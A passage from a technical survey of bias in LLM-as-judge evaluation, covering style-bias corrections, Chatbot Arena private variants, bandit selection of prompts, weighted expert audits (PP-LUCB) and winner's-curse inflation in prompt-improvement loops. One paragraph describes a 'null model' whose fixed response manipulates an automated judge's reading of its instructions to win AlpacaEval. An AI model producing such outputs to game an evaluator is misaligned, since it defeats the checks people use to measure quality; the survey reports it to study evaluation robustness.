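Suppose elaborate answers are rated one unit above terse ones. They may really be one unit better, or the two kinds may be equally good and the judge may add one unit for elaboration. Both explanations predict the same results for every pair, so no number of comparisons can decide between them. Position bias, however, can be detected by showing the judge the same pair in both orders.

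Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real verdicts from 48 pools of answers. They fixed c at different values, refitted the qualities each time, and found that every value explained the verdicts equally well. Using 26 times as many comparisons did not help tell the values apart. They acknowledge that specialists in psychological testing have long known the mathematics, but they object that people who correct automated judges report c as if they had measured it.

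The software still produces a value because it starts from an assumption about quality. The usual Bayesian version assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature. It compares the average apparent quality of candidates with and without the feature, then attributes almost all of the difference to bias (about 99% with the settings in Xu and colleagues' experiments).

### Results on fifteen judges

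Xu and colleagues' experiment in the first section, which used answers of known quality, shows what the correction does when its assumption holds. Each answer was an overview of the Moon made of six statements, each either true or false. Half the answers also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no facts and were assigned almost independently of quality. Fifteen judges compared every pair of 30 such answers in both orders. The table shows how many of the five fully correct answers reached the top five.

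| Judge | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | **82%** |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | **76%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | **87%** |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 64% | **86%** |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | **100%** |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12% | 8% |

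The correction helped inexpensive judges whose scores tracked quality but also favored elaboration. It did not help the strongest judges, or one whose scores barely tracked quality. Of the five large gains, only those for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant, because the other three judges scored too few pools for the test.

The perfect scores don't show that the strongest judges are free of bias. Each of the seven judged only one to three pools, and the top five answers were easy to identify because every other answer contained at least one false statement. GPT-5.1's estimated preference for elaboration was 0.14 in log-odds, or about 24 Elo points. That didn't lower its score here, but it is more than the 13 points between the first and fourth models on Arena's list.

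In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version in every pair with equal content. However, it marked down obvious filler, so it favors text that sounds substantial rather than length itself.

Taking a majority over both orders, the standard remedy for position bias, left the average for the five biased judges at 61%. A simpler method, which removes the part of each rating that length predicts, matched the full model at 85%, but its success depends on the same assumption.

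### When the correction does harm

If better answers tend to be longer, correcting for length removes some of the credit they deserve. Xu and colleagues found this on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, where longer summaries tended to be better. The correction reduced the share of the best summaries that reached the top from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, the share fell from 58% to 52%. GPT-4's preference for detail influenced those rankings, so the drop on Nectar shows a loss of agreement with GPT-4 but not necessarily a loss of quality.

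The opposite happened on LLMBar, whose adversarial pairs contain a worse answer that looks better. Correcting for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human verdicts from 58% to 86% on one adversarial subset and from 63% to 80% on another, but hardly changed it on ordinary pairs. However, Xu and colleagues fitted this correction to human labels, which contain information that comparisons lack.

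In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily and then became a loss as the correlation between quality and the feature rose. The break-even correlation depended mostly on the size of the bias and the number of candidates, ranging from 0.22 for a bias of 0.5 in log-odds to 0.60 for a very strong bias of 3.

A 55-to-45 preference is a bias of 0.2, smaller than any bias in the simulations, so its break-even point is probably lower still. Small biases are the riskiest to correct in this way because there is little error to remove, and a modest link between length and quality can make the correction worse than the bias. When a simulated judge had no bias, the correction reduced the share of top answers found from 86% to 79%.

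### Trusted anchors and paired renderings

A few trusted verdicts, which Xu and colleagues call anchors, can supply the missing information. A team collects them for some pairs, from people or a much stronger judge, and ranks the candidates with and without the correction. It uses the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

This check rarely approves a harmful correction, but it also rejects many useful ones. In 6,000 simulated decisions with five anchors, Xu and colleagues saw two harmful approvals, and with ten or more anchors they saw none. The decisions came from only 60 pools, so the true rate of harmful approvals could still be as high as 6% of pools. With 40 anchors, the check approved 59% of useful corrections. On the pools where correction helps, the share of top answers found was 76% with the check, compared with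 85% when the correction is always on.

Forty anchors from a strong judge cost about 14 cents, ten times as much as judging one pool with GPT-4o-mini. Over 100 pools, they add only about a tenth to the cost of judging. But a team can reuse the decision only while the relationship between the feature and quality stays the same, so the team needs new anchors for a new kind of task.

The other way out is to render the same content in two styles. Xu and colleagues wrote each answer once tersely and once with empty elaboration, and gave both versions a single quality parameter. When the judge compares the two versions, quality cancels:

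log-odds that the judge picks the elaborate version = c, plus or minus κ for position

The trick in the proof no longer works, because adding δx would give one parameter two different values. The verdicts now contain evidence about c. With eight pieces of content, the best value of c fit the verdicts about 49,000 times as well as the worst value within one unit of it. With 40 pieces, the evidence was far stronger. When Xu and colleagues analyzed the same verdicts without linking the two versions, they again found no evidence about c.

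Paired rendering replaces the assumption about quality across the whole pool with a narrower one, that rewriting leaves quality unchanged. A team can check this by asking experts to compare the two versions. If the experts also prefer the elaborate version, part of c reflects a real difference in quality. The method requires control over the text, which is easy with a pool of answers, but a leaderboard operator would have to rewrite the answers of the models it ranks. A judge's reaction to one kind of elaboration also may not carry over to another.

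### Does a larger statistical model escape?

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that a fuller model can remove several biases without new data. For a comparison by judge r, their equation is:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_(A,r) − λ_(B,r)

In this equation, γ is position bias and λ_(A,r) is judge r's affinity for model A. The full statistical model adds a term for length and combines the comparisons with numerical scores. Fitting it to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench gave an estimated affinity of +0.411 for models from the judge's own family, or about 71 Elo points. The corrected and uncorrected rankings disagreed on the order of about one pair of models in ten.

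The objection applies to only some of these terms. Position varies between comparisons, so the regression can estimate position bias from the verdicts. Length varies between one model's answers, so the regression can estimate its effect too, although, as with style control, some of the apparent length bias may be a preference for better content. But when GPT-4 is the only judge, membership in the judge's family is a fixed feature of each model, so Xu and colleagues' proof applies to it. OpenAI's models might be stronger by 0.411, or GPT-4 might favor them by that amount.

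A ridge penalty, which pulls the estimates toward zero, determines the choice between these explanations. It plays the same role as the Bayesian assumption above, and the result is sound only if quality is unrelated to family. The numerical scores add information about the affinity only if GPT-4 favors its family less when scoring answers than when comparing them, and Katoch and colleagues offer no evidence that it does.

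Judges from several families would help, because a model would then share a family with one judge but not the others. But adding δ to a model's strength and subtracting δ from every judge's affinity for it leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the ratings also require assuming that each model's affinities average about zero across the judges. Any preference that all the judges share remains in the ratings.

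These estimates should be read with caution. Katoch and colleagues give no confidence interval for the affinity. Their printed interval for position bias, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, although the upper end is probably a misprint for −0.076. They also report that the correction raised the ratings of models affiliated with the judge's provider, whereas removing a favorable bias should lower them. In their simulations, the full model needed fewer comparisons than simple win rates to recover the true ranking, but a simulation cannot show that quality and family are unrelated in real models.

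Arena made a similar correction in May 2026 that avoids the objection. After it began inserting battles into ordinary chats, it found that voters favored the model on the left and models from the same organization as the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias. The same model appears on both sides and after replies from different organizations, so Arena can estimate both effects from the votes.

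### Private variants

Developers can also select a winner before the public ranking begins, by testing variants privately and publishing only the score of the one they release. Singh and colleagues identified 10 such variants from Google and 27 from Meta on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. Yang and Chen used Meta's 27 as their reference case.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of the advantage gained by submitting several variants of a model and keeping the best score. Two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. At that density, a 35-point bias would raise a model about eight places.

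Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but publishing the higher of two noisy scores produces a winner's curse. The dispute is about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of roughly 50 to 100 points from 10 to 20 variants, though the figures in their paper are inconsistent. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation drew the variants' scores from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen, so that choice determined the result. The simulated gains also combine luck with real differences between variants, and finding the better variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark.

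Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points to the best score among 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula from the section on the winner's curse gives a similar figure of about 14 points, with noise of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Noise alone therefore doesn't produce a 100-point gain, but 14 points is still at least as large as the gap between the first and fourth models on Arena's current list.

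New votes after release shrink this part of the error. If the 3,000 earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 new ones leaves 60% of it, or about 8 points. But new votes don't remove a style bonus, so a developer who picks the best of 27 variants keeps the part of the gain that came from style.

One of Meta's entries, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, shows how this can happen. In April 2025, the arena's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator also said it would add the publicly released version to the arena and tighten its rules.

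The rules have changed several times since then:

- In May 2025, LMArena began to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes from after its release, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.
- In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for every model that had undergone anonymous testing, however many variants there were.
- By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that offered early access through Arena had to confirm that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

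Developers may still test multiple variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but the 2026 policy includes neither rule. Willison, a software developer, objected to Arena's first response on publishing scores because the unpublished ones would help readers judge how a model developer reached its position. If readers knew the number of variants and their scores, they could estimate how much luck inflated the published result. They would still need evidence from outside the arena to estimate the style bonus.

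### Training for the leaderboard

Besides choosing among finished variants, developers can train a model on the kind of data a leaderboard uses. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that a static test with an automated judge does not represent its human leaderboard. The result still holds for automated leaderboards, although some of the gain may reflect better answers to that kind of prompt.

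In 2024, a team led by Xiaosen Zheng demonstrated the extreme case, an entrant with no useful quality. Their "null model" gave every question the same response, which they designed to interfere with how the judge read its instructions. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, equivalent to a lead of more than 300 Elo points over the baseline model. Length control could not remove the advantage because the advantage did not come from length. The attack works only on automated judges, since a human voter would immediately see that the response did not answer the question.

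## Choosing checkpoints and prompts with bandit algorithms

An arena keeps collecting battles for every model on its list. A team with 50 checkpoints or 200 prompts usually can't run that many comparisons, so it might use a bandit algorithm to allocate its judge calls. This saves many evaluations when the judge is fair, but a judge's bias affects both the final choice and the amount of evidence collected about each checkpoint or prompt.

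### How three algorithms spend judge calls

In this section, one evaluation means giving an arm a new question and having the judge score the answer from 0 to 1.

Upper-confidence-bound selection (UCB) gives each arm an optimistic estimate:

upper bound = average score + √(2 ln t / m)

Here m is the number of evaluations the arm has had and t is the total for all arms. After evaluating each arm once, the algorithm always evaluates the arm with the highest bound. Suppose t is 1,000, one arm averages 0.75 over 400 evaluations, and another averages 0.70 over 100. Their bounds are 0.94 and 1.07, so the algorithm evaluates the second arm next, because its average is less certain. As that arm's evaluations accumulate, its bound falls toward its average, and the algorithm switches to another arm unless this one really is better.

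LUCB (lower and upper confidence bounds) is designed to find the best arm with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the leader, which is the arm with the highest average, and the challenger, which is the arm with the highest upper bound among the rest.
2. Evaluate both.
3. Stop if the leader's lower bound is above the challenger's upper bound. Otherwise, start another round.

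Successive halving divides a fixed budget equally between rounds. In each round, it evaluates all surviving arms equally often, then drops the worse half. With 16 prompts and 6,400 judge calls, each of the four rounds uses 1,600 calls, so each surviving prompt gets 100, 200, 400 and then 800 evaluations. The two finalists end up with 1,500 each, compared with 400 under an even split.

Developers have long used successive halving to stop weak training runs early. The prompt-selection method from the first section works very similarly, dropping the weakest prompt each round. In 2023 Pryzant and colleagues used UCB to decide which rewritten prompts an automatic prompt editor should keep. A 2026 variant of LUCB, described below, chooses among combinations of a model and a prompt.

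### A bonus for the worse arm

Suppose experts would pass 70% of checkpoint A's answers and 68% of checkpoint B's. B writes longer answers, and the judge passes 71% of them, a bonus of 3 percentage points. The table shows how often A has the higher average judge score when both checkpoints have the same number of evaluations.

| Evaluations per checkpoint | Fair judge picks A | Biased judge picks A |
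|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | **44%** |
| 1,000 | 83% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | **6%** |

As with the long answer in the first section, more evaluations make the wrong choice more likely.

LUCB makes the same mistake: it will report B as the better checkpoint with 95% confidence, because its confidence level refers to apparent quality. The number of evaluations it needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the apparent gap, so the size of the bonus also affects when it stops.

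| Bonus for B | Apparent gap | Eventual choice | Evaluations needed, relative to a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | A | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | A | 4 times as many |
| 0.02 | 0 | Neither | No reliable stopping point |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | B | 4 times as many |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | B | A quarter |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | B | **A sixteenth** |

Once the bonus is more than twice the true gap, the algorithm stops sooner than it would with a fair judge. When candidates are nearly equal, even a small bias can exceed that threshold. A team might take the early stop as a sign that the choice was easy.

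### Arms that disappear early

Another problem is that successive halving and similar methods stop collecting data about an arm once they drop it, so nothing later can reverse the decision.

In one example, a bandit algorithm chooses among 16 prompts. The best is terse and has a true pass rate of 0.70. Eight wordy prompts have a true pass rate of 0.68, but the judge passes 0.71 of their answers. The other seven are clearly worse. The first round keeps eight prompts, so the best one is eliminated if all eight wordy prompts score higher. This happens about 15% of the time with 100 evaluations per prompt, 27% with 1,000 and 74% with 10,000. With an unbiased judge, it would happen about 5% of the time with 100 evaluations per prompt and almost never with 10,000.

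Using experts only for the final round, as many teams do, doesn't help here, because the cheap judge used in the early rounds has already dropped the best prompt. A more forgiving rule would keep every arm whose score is within the largest plausible bonus of the cutoff, after allowing for noise. With a margin of 0.03, the terse prompt would almost always survive, though the team would then need something other than the judge to choose among the survivors. Saving the answers from dropped arms also helps, because experts can check some of them later.

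### Errors that adaptive sampling creates with a fair judge

Bandit algorithms distort averages even when the judge has no bias. In 2018 Nie and colleagues proved that for a broad class of these algorithms, including UCB, an arm's average at a fixed time tends to be below its true value.

A small example shows why. Two arms each pass half the time, and each has been evaluated once. A third evaluation goes to the arm with the higher average, or to a random arm if they tie. If one arm passed and the other failed, the failing arm isn't evaluated again, so its average stays at 0, while the passing arm's average drops from 1 to an expected 0.75. Over all the cases, including ties, the expected value of each arm's average is 0.4375, below its true pass rate of 0.5.

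If the team then reports the higher of the two averages, the expected value is 0.6875, which is too high because of the winner's curse. In 2019 Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo explained how these effects combine. Giving more evaluations to high-scoring arms pushes averages down, while stopping once an arm is ahead and choosing the arm with the best average both push the reported average up.

| Source of error | Direction | Effect of more evaluations |
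|---|---|---|
| Sampling high-scoring arms more often | Averages too low, especially for arms abandoned after a bad start | Shrinks if the arm gets them |
| Stopping when one arm is ahead | Leader's average too high | Shrinks |
| Choosing the arm with the best average | Winner's average too high | Shrinks |
| Judge's bias toward a feature | Averages too high for arms with the feature | **None** |

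If LUCB's confidence intervals hold at every possible stopping time, they can account for the first three errors but not the fourth. The errors can also reinforce each other. A good arm without the favored feature gets fewer evaluations, so a low early estimate of its quality is less likely to be corrected.

### Worst cases when arms share a model

Evaluating thousands of prompts even once each may cost too much. Some bandit algorithms therefore describe each prompt by a list x of d features, such as its length and number of examples, and assume that its quality is xᵀθ, the sum of those features weighted by θ. They evaluate a few prompts, estimate θ from the results, and predict the quality of the rest.

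Small biases can add up in these predictions. Suppose the judge's bias on any prompt is at most ε in either direction and the noise has averaged out. If a share wᵢ of the evaluations goes to prompt i, and V is the sum of wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, then a least-squares fit gives:

error in the prediction for prompt x = |Σ wᵢBᵢ xᵀV⁻¹xᵢ| ≤ ε√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≤ ε√d

The first inequality holds because an average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. The second uses a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which guarantees that some choice of prompts keeps xᵀV⁻¹x at or below d for every prompt in the pool. Picking the prompt with the best prediction then loses at most 2ε√d. For a bias of ε = 0.01 and d = 25 features, the loss is at most 0.10, compared with at most 0.02 if the team judged every prompt separately.

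Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz proved a guarantee of this form in 2020 for linear models that are slightly wrong for any reason, including a biased judge. An earlier construction by Du and colleagues implies that no method can do much better in the worst case without examining essentially every arm. The worst case requires an unfavorable pattern of biases across the arms. If the bias is a weighted sum of the features, such as a fixed bonus per word, the model fits apparent quality and the loss stays within 2ε.

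Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study biased comparisons in a more general setting. In each of T episodes, a learner tries a policy, and M sources, which may be people or automated judges, compare the result with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's preference probabilities can differ from those of an ideal judge by at most ω in total over all the episodes. Regret is the learner's total shortfall, compared with the best policy, in the chance that an ideal judge prefers its result. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm guarantees:

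regret ≤ √(T/M) + ω

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the larger of these two terms. Adding sources reduces the first term, which comes from noise, but not ω, because in the worst case all the sources share the same bias. A judge that is off by 5 percentage points in every episode has an ω of 0.05T, so the guaranteed limit on loss per episode stops improving at roughly 5 points, however long the learner runs.

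Ignoring the bias can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a naive algorithm, which treats the verdicts as unbiased, has a regret of about ω√T. With one source, 10,000 episodes and an ω of 10, the formulas give a regret of 110 for their algorithm and 1,000 for the naive one. The naive algorithm's confidence region allows only for noise, so it can exclude the truth, and the algorithm then follows the biased estimate for many episodes. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to episodes in which its estimates are uncertain.

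### Why judge scores alone cannot settle the choice

These bounds assume that the total bias is limited. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, drop that assumption and prove that no algorithm can then find the best arm from judge scores alone. Their proof uses two arms that the judge passes equally often:

| | Expert's score if the judge fails the answer | Expert's score if the judge passes it | True quality |
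|---|---|---|---|
| First arm | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Second arm | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In a second hypothetical world, the arms have swapped places. The judge passes half of each arm's answers in both worlds, so the data look the same. An algorithm that picks the first arm with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other. One of these probabilities is at least a half, whatever the algorithm does and however many scores it collects. Xu and colleagues' proof about arena ratings uses the same kind of argument.

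In one of Ao and colleagues' simulations, four arms had true pass rates of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and selection by judge scores alone was never correct. This shows that selection can fail completely, but not how likely that is. Their basic setup adds 0.1 to every arm's scores, which can't change the order. The failure must therefore come from an additional bias that differs between arms, and they don't state its size.

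### Why audits need weights

The remedy is to have experts check some of the answers, which Ao and colleagues call auditing. A team with little expert time will want to audit only the cases where the judge seems doubtful. Those cases are not typical, so a team that averages the experts' scores without correcting for this can pick the wrong arm even with unlimited audits.

Ao and colleagues give an example in which the team audits every answer with a judge score above 0.5 and a small share of the others. The judge's scores for both arms are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the first arm, the expert always agrees with the judge, so its true quality is 0.5. For the second, the expert gives full marks to every answer the judge scored below 0.5, and one minus the judge's score to the rest, so its true quality is 0.625. If the team audits 10% of the low-scoring answers, the expert's scores on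 the audited answers average 0.70 for the first arm and 0.32 for the second. The second arm is better but appears less than half as good as the first, because the team rarely checks its best answers.

Weighting fixes this if the team decides on audits at random with known probabilities. An answer that had a 10% chance of an audit stands for ten similar answers, so its result counts ten times. If S is the judge's score, Y the expert's score, p the probability of an audit, and A equals 1 if the audit took place and 0 otherwise, then:

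corrected score = S + (A/p) × (Y − S)

A/p averages 1, so the corrected score averages Y, whatever the judge's bias. For example, suppose the judge's scores for an arm average 0.71 over 1,000 answers, and the team audits 100 of those answers at random. If the judge scored those 100 answers 0.03 too high on average, the corrected average is 0.68.

The method requires every kind of answer to have some chance of being audited. If the team never audits a certain kind, it learns nothing about the judge's bias on those answers.

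### How PP-LUCB works

Ao and colleagues build this correction into LUCB and call the result PP-LUCB, for prediction-powered lower and upper confidence bounds. It works as follows:

1. Calculate each arm's average corrected score and a confidence interval around it.
2. Find the leader and the challenger, as in LUCB, and stop if their intervals no longer overlap.
3. Otherwise, give each of the two a new question and have the judge score the answers.
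4. Set the audit probability for each answer, with a fixed minimum, and record it. The probability is higher for kinds of answers on which past audits found larger errors.
5. Draw at random whether to audit, add the result to the arm's correction, and return to step 1.

The best probability of auditing an answer is proportional to the judge's root-mean-square error on that kind of answer. If the average squared error is five times as large for one kind as for another, the best audit probability is √5, or about 2.2, times as high. In a simulation with these numbers, this rule cut costs by 21% when the error sizes were known in advance and by 8% when a simplified version had to learn them.

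If the intervals hold at all times with 95% probability, PP-LUCB picks the wrong arm at most 5% of the time. This is true even if the judge is very poor, because the guarantee depends on the random audits. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method in simulations with judges whose bias would turn a 50% probability into 82%, judges whose errors were highly correlated, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The intervals remained valid each time, and the method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

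But a poor judge makes the audits less efficient. For checkpoints A and B, suppose the judge and the expert disagree on one answer in ten, and the team audits a random 10% of all answers. With 10,000 evaluations per checkpoint, the corrected averages put A first 91% of the time, compared with 6% for the judge alone. At Ao and colleagues' example prices of 1 cent per judge call and 20 cents per audit, the evaluations and audits cost $300 per checkpoint. For the same money, the team could buy 1,500 expert verdicts per checkpoint and pick A 88% of the time without a judge. The judge adds only 3 percentage points, and it would need to agree with the experts more often to save much money.

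### PP-LUCB in tests

PP-LUCB did best in a test on assigning priorities to customer support tickets. It picked the best of three combinations of a model and a prompt in all 40 trials. It audited about 10% of cases, which cut audit costs by 90% compared with checking every case.

The test was easier than that result suggests. All three combinations had an accuracy of roughly 0.85. Their final scores were 0.852, 0.682 and 0.284, and the differences came from a penalty for long outputs, which a program can calculate without an expert. The judge also saw the correct priority when it scored each answer, which would not be possible in a real deployment.

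It is also unclear whether these trials reached the promised level of confidence. Each ended after at most 200 evaluations. Even if all 200 had gone to a single arm, the published formula would give an interval extending more than 3 points on either side of the arm's estimated score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Either the trials used narrower intervals, or the algorithm returned the leading arm when the trial ended.

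PP-LUCB did much worse on MT-Bench, where it had to identify GPT-4 as the best of six older models according to human preferences. It succeeded in 32% of 40 trials, compared with 17% for a random guess. Accuracy rose from 20% at a 5% audit rate to 45% at a 50% audit rate. Ao and colleagues say they ran ten trials at each rate, in which case the 45% can't be exact. They attribute the poor result to close competition among the top models and to the judge's biases.

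In a third test, the best designs led the next group by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. PP-LUCB picked one of the two best designs in 75% of trials at an audit rate of 6%, and in 85% at an audit rate of 50%. It picked one of the two worst in only 3 of 400 trials, so it rarely made a large mistake even when it couldn't distinguish designs with similar scores.

A November 2026 revision of the work tests the stopping rule directly. The four arms had true pass rates of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, but the judge scored the second arm highest. In 1,000 runs, the intervals always contained the true values, but no run had stopped by round 2,000, when the average interval was still 11 points wide. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so separating the top two arms would take on the order of 100 million rounds.

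The corrected averages were useful long before that. Relying on the judge alone would have led to choosing the second arm, a loss of 0.05. The corrected choice lost 0.069 on average after 100 rounds, 0.052 after 250, 0.026 after 1,000 and 0.013 after 2,000. The correction made the choice worse at first, because a few heavily weighted audits add a lot of noise, but it began to do better than the judge alone somewhere between 250 and 500 rounds. A team with a small budget could reasonably use the corrected averages to choose an arm, but it shouldn't expect a certificate that the choice is right.

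### Labels that score several arms at once

The revised work also describes a way to audit with fewer labels when one label can score every arm. If four prompts are used to classify the same customer question, an expert can check all four answers by supplying the correct category.

Ao and colleagues tested this on 385 questions from bank customers, using two models with two prompts each. All four combinations gave the same answer to 338 questions, so they were either all right or all wrong, and labeling those questions could not affect the comparison. To find a combination within 1 percentage point of the best, random labeling needed 222 labels on average. Labeling only questions on which the answers differed needed 28, and choosing among those questions adaptively needed 24. Including the cost of generating the answers, the second method cost 82% less than random labeling, and the third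 cost 9% less than the second.

Checking only the disputed cases is safe for comparing arms because the skipped questions contribute exactly zero to the difference between them, unlike earlier, when checking only the doubtful cases was misleading. Checking only the disputed cases would still give a wrong estimate of each arm's accuracy.

The shortcut isn't available when experts compare two answers, because their verdict applies only to that pair. On MT-Bench, Ao and colleagues compared ways of choosing which human verdicts to buy to identify a model within 0.05 of the best. A method that ignored the judge cost 1,133 units, where one unit is the price of one human verdict. Using the judge's scores to look for the most informative verdicts reduced the cost to 1,098, a saving of 3%. Concentrating verdicts where the judge's errors varied most, the principle behind PP-LUCB's audit rule, raised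 it to 1,539. That rule aims to estimate each model's quality more precisely, so it can use verdicts on comparisons that are already settled.

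## Loops in which each winner becomes the next starting point

A repeated improvement loop writes new candidates from each winner, so every batch starts with whatever bias helped the last winner. The judge can then favor candidates with more of it. A bandit algorithm, by contrast, chooses from a fixed list and can never return a candidate more biased than the most biased one on that list.

### The breeder's equation

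Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short rule:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, and heritability is the share of that lead that their offspring inherit. Suppose a loop makes K candidates per round and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's lead over its batch divides into quality, bias and noise as in a single selection. The next batch inherits the first two, so each round adds:

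quality: κ_K × σ_Q² / σ_S

bias: κ_K × σ_B² / σ_S

Noise increases σ_S, so quality and bias both advance more slowly, but still in the ratio σ_Q² to σ_B². The table shows a loop with four candidates per round (κ₄ = 1.03), a bias with a standard deviation of 0.3, and no noise.

| | Varied candidates (σ_Q = 1) | Near-identical candidates (σ_Q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality added per round | 0.99 | 0.03 |
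| Bias added per round | 0.09 | **0.29** |
| Quality after ten rounds | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| Bias after ten rounds | 0.9 | **2.9** |
| Share of the rise in score that is real | 92% | 10% |

A judge that picked once from 40 near-identical candidates would choose a winner with about 0.6 of bias. Ten rounds of four candidates each also use 40 candidates, but they accumulate almost five times as much bias.

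The calculation assumes that new candidates match their parent's quality and bias on average and vary by the same amount in every round. Both assumptions can fail. If most changes make the candidate worse, each batch's average quality is below its parent's. If the easy improvements run out, σ_Q shrinks while the candidates may still vary in length or tone, so a loop's results can start out like those in the left column and end like those in the right. Quality can even fall steadily. With near-identical candidates and a correlation of −0.5 between bias and quality, each round lowers quality by 0.02 while the score rises by 0.27.

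A rule that accepts only higher scores limits the damage if the judge is free of noise and never changes. The score cannot fall, so after T rounds:

Q_start − Q_T ≤ B_T − B_start

If no candidate's bias is larger than ε in either direction, the final version is at most 2ε worse than the starting point, however long the loop runs. It may still be far worse than the version the loop would have reached with a fair judge. The 2ε limit no longer holds if the judge changes during the loop, which is why *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats loops with a fixed evaluator separately from loops that also revise the evaluator.

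### A winner's curse in loops without a judge

The most careful measurements come from loops without a judge. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a program to score each candidate against known answers, so B is zero and any overstatement comes from noise and from reusing the same test items.

In each of 20 rounds, a small Qwen model received its current instruction and four mistakes it had made, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program scored each version on the same set of 16, 64 or 256 items, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured the real change on another 600 items that the loop never used. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC) and bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses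 in advance and ran each setting eight times.

In separate runs, they scored every proposal on the 600 items. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Stronger models were only a little better at proposing changes.

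Accepting only apparent improvements overstates progress more when most proposals are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 1 point and the noise in its measured effect has a standard deviation of 1 point. The loop accepts the rewrite about 16% of the time, when noise raises the measured effect by more than 1 point. The noise in those cases averages about 1.5 points, so the loop records an average gain of about half a point for a change that lowers accuracy by 1 point.

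The table shows the final results of the main study, in percentage points of accuracy. Inflation is the score on the selection items minus accuracy on the 600 other items.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
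| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | **19.6** | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points for 256 items. This reduction in error was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On Banking77, the reported score rose 12.5 points with 16 items, while real accuracy fell slightly. More items also led to larger real gains on TREC, but not on mathematics.

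With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction grew from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten. An instruction that happens to suit those items keeps its advantage as long as the loop reuses them, whereas luck on a fresh set each round would not carry over. Within the loop, this luck acts like a bias, though testing on new items would reveal it.

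Newer models and established tools showed the same problem. When Qwen3.5-4B started from an already competent instruction in loops with 16 items, the reported gains averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77 across the four planned runs per task. The real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a prompt optimizer that rewrites instructions after reflecting on failures. When GEPA started from its own best prompt with 16 validation items, the reported improvement was 25 points on each task, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so this doesn't undermine their published results.

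### Lucky winners and stricter acceptance rules

A lucky winner may also block later progress. Suppose an instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but gets 12 of the 16 selection items right, a score of 75%. A new version with a true accuracy of 65% must get at least 13 right to replace it. If the two instructions' luck on these items is unrelated, this happens only about 13% of the time.

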